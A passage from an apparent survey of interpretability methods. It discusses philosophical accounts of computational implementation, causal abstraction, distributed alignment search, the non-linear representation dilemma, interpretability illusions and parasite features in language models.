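Chalmers objects that Putnam reproduced only a trace, the list of states from a single run. An automaton's rules also cover runs that did not happen. If state $B$ follows state $A$, it must do so however the system reached $A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a rock that warms one degree at a time in the morning sun, with its successive temperatures labelled 0, 1, 0, 1. In the evening, the same rock might instead cool from the same starting temperature. An automaton may also have states that never occur in a particular run,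 and Putnam's construction gives these no physical counterpart.

However, Chalmers shows that the construction is easy to repair. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for $A, B, A, B$ and so on, and with the dial at 2, they can stand for a sequence that starts from a state the first sequence doesn't include. A rock with these two parts implements every automaton that has no inputs.

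Inputs make the task harder because the next state depends on them, but a system can still pass if it records every input. For example, suppose one machine always outputs 0 and adds each input to a list. A second machine tests whether each input is prime, then outputs 0 regardless of the answer. The first machine's list is in one state after the input 7 and another after 8, so we can label these states "found a prime" and "found no prime". If the first machine also has a dial, it has a counterpart for every step of the prime tester. The first machine therefore implements the prime tester, even though only the person who chose the labels worked out which inputs were prime.

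Chalmers' solution is to describe computations by automata whose states are lists of substates, $[S^1, \ldots, S^n]$, each with its own rule. In a physical implementation, every substate must correspond to a separate region, and the causal relations between regions must match the rules for all combinations of substates, including those that never occur in practice. Few physical systems have the structure that a complex automaton of this kind requires.

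Some philosophers were not persuaded. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that over a finite time every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. The weaker claim is less of a problem for circuit research, because a trace gives no information about the effects of interventions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different restriction, proposed by Anderson and Piccinini, which requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The warming rock fails this test because its temperature also indicates how many steps have happened, which the label 0 does not.

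### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also define implementation by causal structure, but they use causal abstraction to make the definition precise. A system $L$ implements a computation $H$ if

$$H \text{ is a constructive abstraction of } \tau(L) \text{ for some } \tau \in \mathcal{C}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a translation that loses no information, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of translations that we allow.

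The equality network, for example, matched its algorithm only after a rotation. But allowing such translations means dropping Chalmers' requirement of separate physical regions, because a rotated coordinate can depend on every neuron in a layer.

Two small circuits show how much a translation can change. Both have four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. Let $\mathrm{same}(u,v)$ be 1 if $u$ and $v$ are equal and 0 otherwise.

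- The two-step circuit computes $B_1 = \mathrm{same}(A_1, A_2)$ and $B_2 = \mathrm{same}(A_3, A_4)$, then outputs $\mathrm{same}(B_1, B_2)$.
- The direct circuit computes $D_1 = \mathrm{same}(A_1, A_2)$. It also computes the final answer $D_2$ from all four inputs at once, and outputs $D_2$.

The translation sets $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = \mathrm{same}(D_1, D_2)$. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, both $D_1$ and $D_2$ are 0, so $B_2$ is 1. This is correct because the last two inputs are equal. The translation loses no information, so if $\mathcal{C}$ includes it, the direct circuit implements the two-step one.

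Yet $D_1$ has no effect on the direct circuit's output, whereas setting $B_1$ to 1 in the two-step circuit changes the output for these inputs from 0 to 1. To get the same effect in the direct circuit, the experimenter must set $D_1$ to 1 and also replace the rule for $D_2$ with $\mathrm{same}(A_3, A_4)$. This rule compares the second pair of inputs, which the direct circuit never does separately.

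Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that the direct circuit does not really use the two-step method. They still accept that it implements the method, because every intervention on the two-step circuit has a counterpart on the direct circuit with the right effect, and these counterparts combine as ordinary interventions do. They think the intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that a true claim of implementation may explain very little.

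A good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match and whether the two answers agree. If the child uses the two-step method and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. We would have no such reason to expect success if the child uses the direct method, because it has no separate step for comparing the second pair.

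An exact match is not always the best explanation. If a network mistakenly treats one particular pair of different objects as the same, an algorithm with that exception written into its rules will fit the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still be more useful, partly because it lets us describe the exception as an error.

Under this answer to Putnam, a system can implement an algorithm trivially, but explaining the system takes more than showing that it implements the algorithm. This doesn't settle which translations between network and algorithm researchers should allow when they test a network.

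### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens when they allow every translation. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs:** someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- **No lost information:** two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
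- **Reachable answers:** in every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- **Enough room:** the network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- **Correct answers:** the network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The result covers all interventions that use values from actual runs, including runs with earlier interventions. Researchers use these interventions to measure IIA, so the score is 100%.

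Let $\varphi$ be the alignment map, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on the base and source inputs. The swap for a variable $V$ is

$$h_{\text{new}} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_s)_V,\; \varphi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The intervention uses $\varphi$ to translate both sets of activations into coordinates, takes $V$'s coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and translates the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), $\varphi$ is a rotation. In the theorem, $\varphi$ can be any one-to-one function that pairs every possible set of activations with a set of coordinates.

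Network A, which adds three numbers and has hidden units $a=x$, $b=y$ and $c=z$, shows how the proof works. Take an algorithm that first computes the product $V = xy$ and then outputs $x+y+z+V-xy$. The last two terms normally cancel, so it gives the correct sum. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and $V$ comes from the source 7, 1, 1, the algorithm predicts $6 + 7 - 2 = 11$. Network A never multiplies anything, but for inputs between 0 and 9 we can build a map that makes the swap succeed:

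1. Store the whole input in every coordinate. The base activations (1, 2, 3) become (123, 123, 123), and the source activations (7, 1, 1) become (711, 711, 711).
2. Assign the first coordinate to $V$. The swap then gives (711, 123, 123), a mixture that no ordinary input produces.
3. Choose activations for this mixture. They must add up to 11, as the algorithm predicts, and must not already be in use. One option is (0.5, 0.5, 10), since the inputs are whole numbers.
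4. Run the rest of the network, which adds these numbers and outputs 11.

The map assigns every other mixture its own activations in the same way. For example, it could map another mixture with a predicted output of 11 to (0.25, 0.75, 10). The map is a large lookup table that already contains the algorithm's predictions, and the network only adds the numbers it receives.

The general proof applies this construction one layer at a time. A single coordinate can give every state its own code because there are countably many states and uncountably many real numbers. If certain activations produce an answer, all sufficiently similar ones do too, so there are uncountably many activations to choose from for countably many mixtures. The spare neuron in each layer preserves the information that later layers need.

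Each coordinate is therefore like the list of inputs in Chalmers' example, and the map supplies the labels. Chalmers' requirement of separate physical regions would rule out the construction, because a coordinate is not a region of the network. Anderson and Piccinini's condition seems to exclude it too, since the whole input can be recovered from the code 711 but not from $V = 7$.

A match is guaranteed for every algorithm that solves the task, so finding a match with one algorithm gives no reason to prefer it over the others. Geiger and colleagues suggest reading the proof more positively, as a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of any suitable algorithm. But this kind of control requires knowing the desired output in advance. In the example, whoever builds the map must first work out that the answer should be 11 and then find activations that produce it.

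The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights loses no information about its input, with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. Reachability is less certain because a language model with a large vocabulary may be unable to produce some tokens, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

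If a layer loses information, the guarantee no longer holds. For instance, no alignment map can match Network B to $a+(b+c)$, because its hidden layer keeps only the sum of $x$ and $y$. Researchers can still rule out an algorithm by showing that the network has discarded information the algorithm needs.

### Learning the maps in practice

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map:

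- Identity maps leave the neurons as they are and assign groups of them to variables.
- Linear maps rotate or reflect the activations, as in DAS.
- Nonlinear maps are reversible neural networks, which can run backwards exactly to recover the original activations. Adding layers or making them wider increases the range of maps they can learn.

The first experiment used the equality task, which compares two pairs of objects, and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, algorithms that start by checking one or both pairs fitted the early layers well but the third much worse, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The apparent location of a variable therefore depended on the kind of map.

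The nonlinear maps also worked on untrained networks. In one with random weights, the best of five maps had an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm that checks both pairs. This was on new examples, so the map had not just memorised its training data.

However, one algorithm stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. It copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that variable and the other three objects. The theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why the maps failed. The nonlinear map learned over 99% of the training swaps when there were only 1,000, but with the usual 1,280,000 it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. They concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity to represent such a complicated function.

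The hidden states help explain the difficulty. Inputs with the same answers for both pairs had very similar activations, even when the objects were different. In the first layer, the closest two such inputs were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest two inputs that differed in at least one answer were 0.011 apart. The network preserved the identity of the first object, but in differences so small that the map could hardly use them.

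Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived the required operations are. Their argument fits the algorithm that copies the first object, but not the other two, which the same kind of map matched almost perfectly.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on indirect-object identification, the name-completion task that the GPT-2 circuit performs. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, the order is ABBA and the answer is Mary. If Mary gave the drink, the order is ABAB and the answer is John. Swapping the variable between sentences with different orders should change which name the model chooses.

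With nonlinear maps, the IIA was 100% for untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 31-million and 70-million models never learned the task, even after full training. Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with them, but less accurately than before training. They suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

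The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task. A model that cannot choose the right name by itself is not running an algorithm that chooses it, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. The map could have learned this computation in training, because the researchers trained each map on a million swaps to produce the name that the algorithm predicted.

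The researchers found no good alignment for one of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, although that version had learned the task. They suspect the problem was in how the map was trained. In another case, a map did not improve for about 2,000 training steps and then improved suddenly, so failing to find a map is weak evidence that none exists.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. A rotation cannot hold an arbitrary lookup table, so some algorithms will fail. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks with a known internal structure. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ each say whether one of three pairs of objects matches. Two algorithms always give the same answer:

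- "$(P$ and $Q)$ or $(Q$ and $R)$"
- "$Q$ and $(P$ or $R)$"

The researchers trained some networks to store the intermediate results of one algorithm in the second hidden layer, and others to store those of its rival. They then tested both algorithms on each kind of network, with these approximate results for that layer:

| Algorithm built into the network | Linear map, built-in algorithm | Linear map, rival | Nonlinear map |
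|---|---|---|---|
| $(P$ and $Q)$ or $(Q$ and $R)$ | 100% | 75% | Almost no difference |
| $Q$ and $(P$ or $R)$ | 100% | 65% | 100% for both |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm, and the nonlinear maps could not. But the researchers had trained the networks to store each variable in its own group of neurons, which is a special case of linear encoding. The result therefore shows that linear maps work when a network encodes variables linearly, but not that networks generally do so.

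The Pythia results also favour linear maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name-completion task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's accuracy rose along with the model's performance, whereas the accuracy of an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they cannot justify the inference formally.

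Linear maps can add abilities too. In some of these tests, their IIA was higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. A rotation also becomes more flexible as the layer gets wider, with 120 independent angles to adjust in 16 dimensions and 523,776 in 1,024. Requiring a map to be linear therefore restricts it much less in a language model than in the small equality network.

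This response depends on the network encoding the algorithm's variables linearly. One reason to expect this is that later layers read from the residual stream through linear maps and can easily use information in that form. Geiger and colleagues also write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. But most searches for such variables have used linear methods, which would tend to miss nonlinear encodings. Small recurrent networks do store some features nonlinearly, and researchers who use only linear maps could wrongly reject a correct algorithm for such a network.

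Results from linear maps also cannot show whether the encoding is linear, because the method assumes that it is. Even a successful linear map may work through a pathway the network does not normally use.

### Testing on unseen inputs

Another response is to require that the map work on new inputs, because a lookup table has no entry for an input that its builder never considered. The results depend heavily on how new the inputs are. In the first Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map still did reasonably well.

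The maps for the randomly initialised version of Alpaca had apparently learned how to handle particular names. Tests with new kinds of input can therefore expose such maps when ordinary test data would not, as they did here.

Unseen examples of the same kind are a much weaker test. The nonlinear map for the untrained equality network scored over 80% on such examples, and so did maps for the wrong algorithm in the networks with a built-in structure. The test with new names distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, but it involved only one algorithm, so it didn't show that a rival algorithm would have failed on the trained model.

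Geiger and colleagues regard this kind of generalisation as central to explanation. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, in which linear alignments helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others should also manage this in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. An alignment is more useful if it predicts whether the model will treat the new currency the same way.

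This response assumes that the network encodes familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same way. If a model represents common names in one set of directions and rare names in another, a map trained on common names will fail on rare ones, even if the model applies the same algorithm to both. A failure could also mean that the model uses the algorithm only for certain inputs, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone.

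### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but penalise complexity, accepting a complicated map only if it improves the score enough. Sutter and colleagues call the underlying problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but without the restriction to linear maps there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth.

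One proposal is to choose the map with the smallest description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe the map plus the number needed to correct its wrong predictions. Suppose a simple map takes 1,000 bits and predicts 90% of yes-or-no answers, while a complex one takes 5,000 bits and predicts them all. Correcting the simple map takes about 0.47 bits per answer. The simple map therefore has the smaller total only up to about 8,500 answers, so collecting more data can be enough to change which map is preferred.

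Researchers had already had the same debate about probes, since a powerful probe can itself learn a task. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed solutions from that literature, including tests of how much a probe can memorise, explicit comparisons of accuracy and complexity, and description length. None of them settled the question. Philosophers have considered a similar restriction on physical computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2019 proposal by Millhouse to favour mappings for which a short program can turn the physical description into the computational one.

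Measuring complexity at several points in training avoids having to choose a single penalty. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, only the more complex maps aligned well at the start of training. Later, maps with one or two layers also aligned perfectly, and by the end a linear map nearly did. This suggests that training made the relevant information easier to use, which a single score from the eight-layer map would not have shown.

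The trend was not entirely smooth. A four-layer map became less accurate at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying mainly on how common each word was and ignoring the context. In the networks with three pairs of objects, some evidence went against the trend. The fit of "$(P$ and $Q)$ or $(Q$ and $R)$" under linear maps rose early in training and then fell in the later layers, while the fit under nonlinear maps stayed almost perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the networks may have encoded the algorithm's variables simply at first and nonlinearly later. If so, a strict penalty on complexity would have led researchers to favour the algorithm early in training and reject it later, although the networks still used it.

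A penalty assumes that networks encode the variables they use simply, by the researcher's measure. Geiger and colleagues give a partial reason to expect simplicity, since both people and neural networks seem to favour compact solutions when they learn to generalise. But a compact algorithm need not have a simple encoding, and the number of layers in a reversible network is only one possible measure of an encoding's simplicity.

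### Comparing with untrained networks

Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights, as they did with Alpaca, and count only the improvement over that baseline. But the comparison is useful only if a trained network can score higher than the baseline. With nonlinear maps, the untrained Pythia models already had an IIA of 100%, and the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower.

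Training changes how easily a map can extract information, which weakens the comparison's assumption that the untrained network shows how much the map can achieve by itself. A random transformer preserves its input and does not systematically bring together inputs that require the same answer. Training can push such inputs close together, as in the equality network, which makes some maps harder to learn. A trained network may therefore score below its untrained baseline even if it has learned something about the task.

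Comparison with an untrained network also cannot show which of two algorithms a trained network uses, since both might beat that baseline. A closer control is to test rival algorithms on the same trained network, with the same kind of map and the same number of training examples. In the networks with a built-in algorithm, this test showed which algorithm was wrong when the maps were linear. A researcher who had tested only the wrong algorithm, with a nonlinear map, could not have told from its score that it was wrong.

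## Alignments that succeed through unused pathways

Allowing only linear alignment maps rules out lookup tables, but a linear map can still combine two quantities the network keeps separate. A swap may then change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts, but through a pathway the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

### How a swap can make gender control number

In English, the form of a verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, not on the subject's gender. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $(g, n)$:

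- $g$ is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Nothing later in the network uses it.
- $n$ is −1 for a singular subject. The network outputs a plural verb if $n$ is above 0.

All the test sentences have singular subjects, such as "the man" or "the woman", so the verb is always singular. A researcher nevertheless proposes that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, and chooses the alignment map

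$$(g, n) \mapsto (g,\; n - 2g).$$

The new first coordinate stands for the gender variable. To swap it from "the woman" into "the man":

1. Translate both states. The base $(-1, -1)$ becomes $(-1, 1)$, and the source $(1, -1)$ becomes $(1, -3)$.
2. Take the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, which gives $(1, 1)$.
3. Translate back by adding twice the first coordinate to the second, which gives $(1, 3)$.

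The swap holds $n - 2g$ fixed, so raising $g$ by 2 raises $n$ by 4, to 3. The verb therefore becomes plural, as the false algorithm predicts. Copying the whole state would have given $(1, -1)$ and a singular verb.

The score depends on which pairs the researcher tests:

| Base | Source | Algorithm's prediction | Network after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Feminine | Plural | Plural |
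| Feminine | Masculine | Singular | Singular |
| Masculine | Masculine | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine | Feminine | Plural | Singular |

Swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing, so the last row fails. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% if every pair has different genders and 75% if all four kinds of pair are equally common.

### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a similar problem and called it an interpretability illusion. Their toy network copies its input $x$ to the output through three hidden units:

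$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries the input's value to the output. With the input 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. Copying $h_3$ from the source would also make the output 5.

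MLP layers have many unused dimensions through which an alignment can succeed. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later in the network.

In the name-completion task, Makelov and colleagues swapped information about which name comes first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction in the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

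| What they copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, as the illusion predicts, but very little of the residual-stream direction's effect. Further experiments gave more evidence that the residual-stream direction genuinely represents name position.

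### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later weights ignore, because activations naturally vary in those directions. Removing the overlap may therefore weaken the representation.

They try to show this with the toy network. Without its disconnected part, the direction of $h_3$ becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one unit that everybody considers genuine. But the swap formula assumes a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. After rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because in a network with a single output, the rescaled remainder always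 points along the output weights. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the network's labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can give the illusory direction the role of $h_3$.

The dispute over GPT-2 is partly about measurement. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of swaps, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently supplies half of the change matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

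Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. A direction that turns one known answer into another fits the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer" and may not work for any other fact.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 represents name position. Wu and colleagues also found a good direction in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of 70%, and almost nothing in the MLP.

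### Comparing a part with the whole

The first row of the GPT-2 table suggests a simpler check. Copying the entire MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying one direction from it weakened that answer considerably. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when a state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must have an opposing effect.

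In a simple example with the same form as the illusion, the input changes a state by (1, 0), but the output depends only on the second coordinate. Copying the whole change has no effect on the output. Copying only the part along the diagonal moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output by 0.5, while copying the perpendicular part moves the state by (0.5, −0.5) and lowers the output by 0.5.

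A zero effect could also mean that two real pathways cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation, because their results suggest that every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream would have to contain such canceling pairs.

Training can favour parts with inflated effects. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a direction makes the predicted answer more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz found in fourteen models that copying a direction trained this way typically had a larger effect than copying the whole final state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the effect of changing the whole input. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction holds the variable.

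The whole-state comparison shows that the gender algorithm is false. It is harder to use when the base and source differ in other ways that affect the answer, because copying the whole state then changes several variables at once.

### States the network does not normally reach

Swapping part of a state can create combinations that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call these divergent representations in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found divergence in practice with DAS, sparse autoencoders and adding average differences between classes.

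Divergence is harmless to many claims if it does not affect the later computation, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway. In one example, the values of three units are added to give a score, and a positive score means class A. On natural inputs, only the first two units are ever active. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B state changes the three units to 0, 0 and 0.5. The answer becomes A, as intended, but only because of the third unit.

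The same patch can have side effects that a test misses. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context variable to this network, the patched state produced class A while the context variable was below 0.75. At 0.9 it produced the third class, which natural states would not do.

One remedy is to add a training term that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. This term reduced divergence in the price task from the Alpaca experiments without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is smaller.

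Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether alignments can succeed through unused pathways by planting such pathways in four language models. The planted pathways were silent on all the benchmark prompts, so any intervention that relied on them was using the wrong mechanism. In a task with "he" and "she", DAS readily found them. Pathways that worked through new units or pushed existing neurons outside their usual range dominated 81–100% of its successful swaps. Distance from natural states did not help identify these swaps, which tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine successes did.

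In a better test, Liu and Chen forced each neuron in later layers to stay within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This detected most swaps that relied on unusual values in individual neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps from standard methods failed the test. But when a planted pathway used unusual combinations of ordinary values, the test caught at most 2.6% of the wrong successes, so the low figure for unmodified models doesn't rule out successful swaps that rely on such combinations.

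Both kinds of check could miss the gender example. If "the women" normally produces a state near (1, 3), the swapped state is ordinary, and only its connection to the input "the man" is wrong.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of such connections. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs into two classes, with a steering direction, which changes the output, but the network does not use the first to control the second. The discriminative direction can be connected to some outputs, and the steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case.

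Any linear swap of one coordinate has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1.$$

It measures the difference between source and base along $r$ and adds the result along $w$. In the gender example, $r$ is (1, 0) and $w$ is (1, 2), so the swap measures gender and changes number. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can match the algorithm under three conditions, with the states centred on zero:

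- **Steering:** states beyond $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ along the steering direction give one output, and states beyond $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$ give the other.
- **Discrimination:** the classes lie on opposite sides along a different direction, each more than $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ from zero.
- **Separation:** the classes are compact enough that

$$\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\,(\delta_{\text{steer}} + \varepsilon_{\text{max}}) < 2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}.$$

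Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from any state to a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction.

The separation condition lets the map amplify differences between classes enough to change the output, while keeping differences within a class too small to change it. Suppose $g$ varied between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects. A swap between two of them would change $n$ by at most 0.4, too little to move it from −1 to 0. If $g$ varied between 0.7 and 1.3, the change could be 1.2, and the verb could become plural.

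The proof also requires the network to give the same output as the algorithm without interventions, because swaps within a class leave the output unchanged. A network that adds correctly meets this requirement, but the network in the gender example does not.

A rotation can also create parasite features, but only under stricter conditions. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, so the swap cannot amplify the difference. With $g$ at −1 and +1, the best rotation in the example only raises $n$ from −1 to 0, which leaves the verb singular. With $g$ at −2 and +2, it could raise $n$ to 1.

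### Gender and number in real models

Sutter and colleagues tried to make subject gender control verb number in Pythia-1B, a language model that handles both kinds of agreement correctly. Their map applied a rotation, then a linear map on two of the coordinates, and they swapped one of those two. The swaps shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs strongly, and more consistently than swaps based on rotation alone.

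In GPT-2 Medium, the extra linear step made little difference. At the best layer, swaps with or without it multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 12. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may be finding parasite features in this model, which would matter because ordinary DAS uses rotations.

Unlike the benchmark whose method it adapted, the experiment included same-gender pairs in training, with an unchanged verb as the target. But the algorithm predicts a plural verb for a swap between two feminine subjects. The experiment therefore shows that swapping gender can control number in Pythia, but not that the model matches the whole algorithm.

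### The carry-one variable

Nobody would seriously propose that gender determines number in English, so a parasite feature there is unlikely to mislead anyone. Addition is a more worrying case. An algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might store whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. This carry-one variable had been proposed in a published benchmark as a plausible part of how models add.

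If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which does not, replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had found no suitable direction in Llama-3.1-8B, but Sutter and colleagues' more flexible map succeeded at layer 20.

They then plotted how the answer changed when they moved test prompts to different points on the plane formed by the map's two coordinates, choosing a prompt at random for each point. Problems with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. Both clusters lay in a region where the answer did not change, so moving a prompt from one cluster to the other had no effect. Swapping only one coordinate moved the prompt outside both clusters and changed the answer.

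The gender example has the same layout. The states (−1, −1) and (1, −1) differ horizontally, but the verb changes only when the state moves upwards.

As a control, they fitted the same kind of map to ordinary number agreement, where singular and plural subjects need different verb forms. Each cluster lay in the region for its own output, so the direction that separated the inputs could also change the verb. The map therefore does not always produce the parasitic layout, but one control case cannot show how often the diagnostic would be right.

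Another test checked whether the carry could make the model add or subtract numbers other than 10. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. Addition never needs a carry that changes the answer by 7, for example, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this direction to carry.

### Control, explanation and self-repair

In the Alpaca paper, Wu and colleagues wrote that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation if its mechanisms abstract those of the network under a particular alignment. In their later reply to Makelov and colleagues, they wrote more specifically that, at 100% IIA, the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. A parasite feature can meet this standard. Someone who only wants to change the verb can use the gender swap, since it does change the network's output.

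However, the usual claim is that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes. By that standard the gender algorithm is false, because the network gives "the woman" a singular verb. The same issue arises in editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so an edit can change what a model says about a fact even if those weights did not store it. Changing the output as intended is therefore enough to justify using an intervention, but explaining the network's behavior also requires evidence that the pathway is active in ordinary runs.

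Sutter and colleagues tested whether Llama uses the two-dimensional carry subspace by removing it. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a reported variation of 0.13 points, so the carry subspace may have mattered slightly more than a random one. But a model that always treated the carry as 0 would fail on about 45% of sums with random digits.

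Self-repair makes this result less conclusive, because later layers may have recovered the carry from another part of the state, as backup heads do in the name-completion circuit. Accuracy can also hide partial damage, since the right answer may still rank first after its score falls. A redundant copy of the carry could also explain why moving prompts between the two clusters left the answers unchanged. Measuring the change in scores, and removing possible backups together with the subspace, would help distinguish an unused pathway from one that the model can replace.

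The results for other amounts avoid this problem because they come from swaps rather than removal. They show that the method could have connected the carry to almost any change in the answer, so its success does not identify the carry mechanism. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a nonlinear form that these maps cannot isolate.

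## Several incompatible graphs for one network

Good tests can reject wrong graphs and still leave several that pass. An explanation is identifiable only if no other explanation satisfies the same criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues checked whether explanations were identifiable, using networks small enough to try every candidate.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

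The team trained small feedforward networks on logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which gates the network computes along the way and where it computes them. The team followed both of the usual strategies exhaustively:

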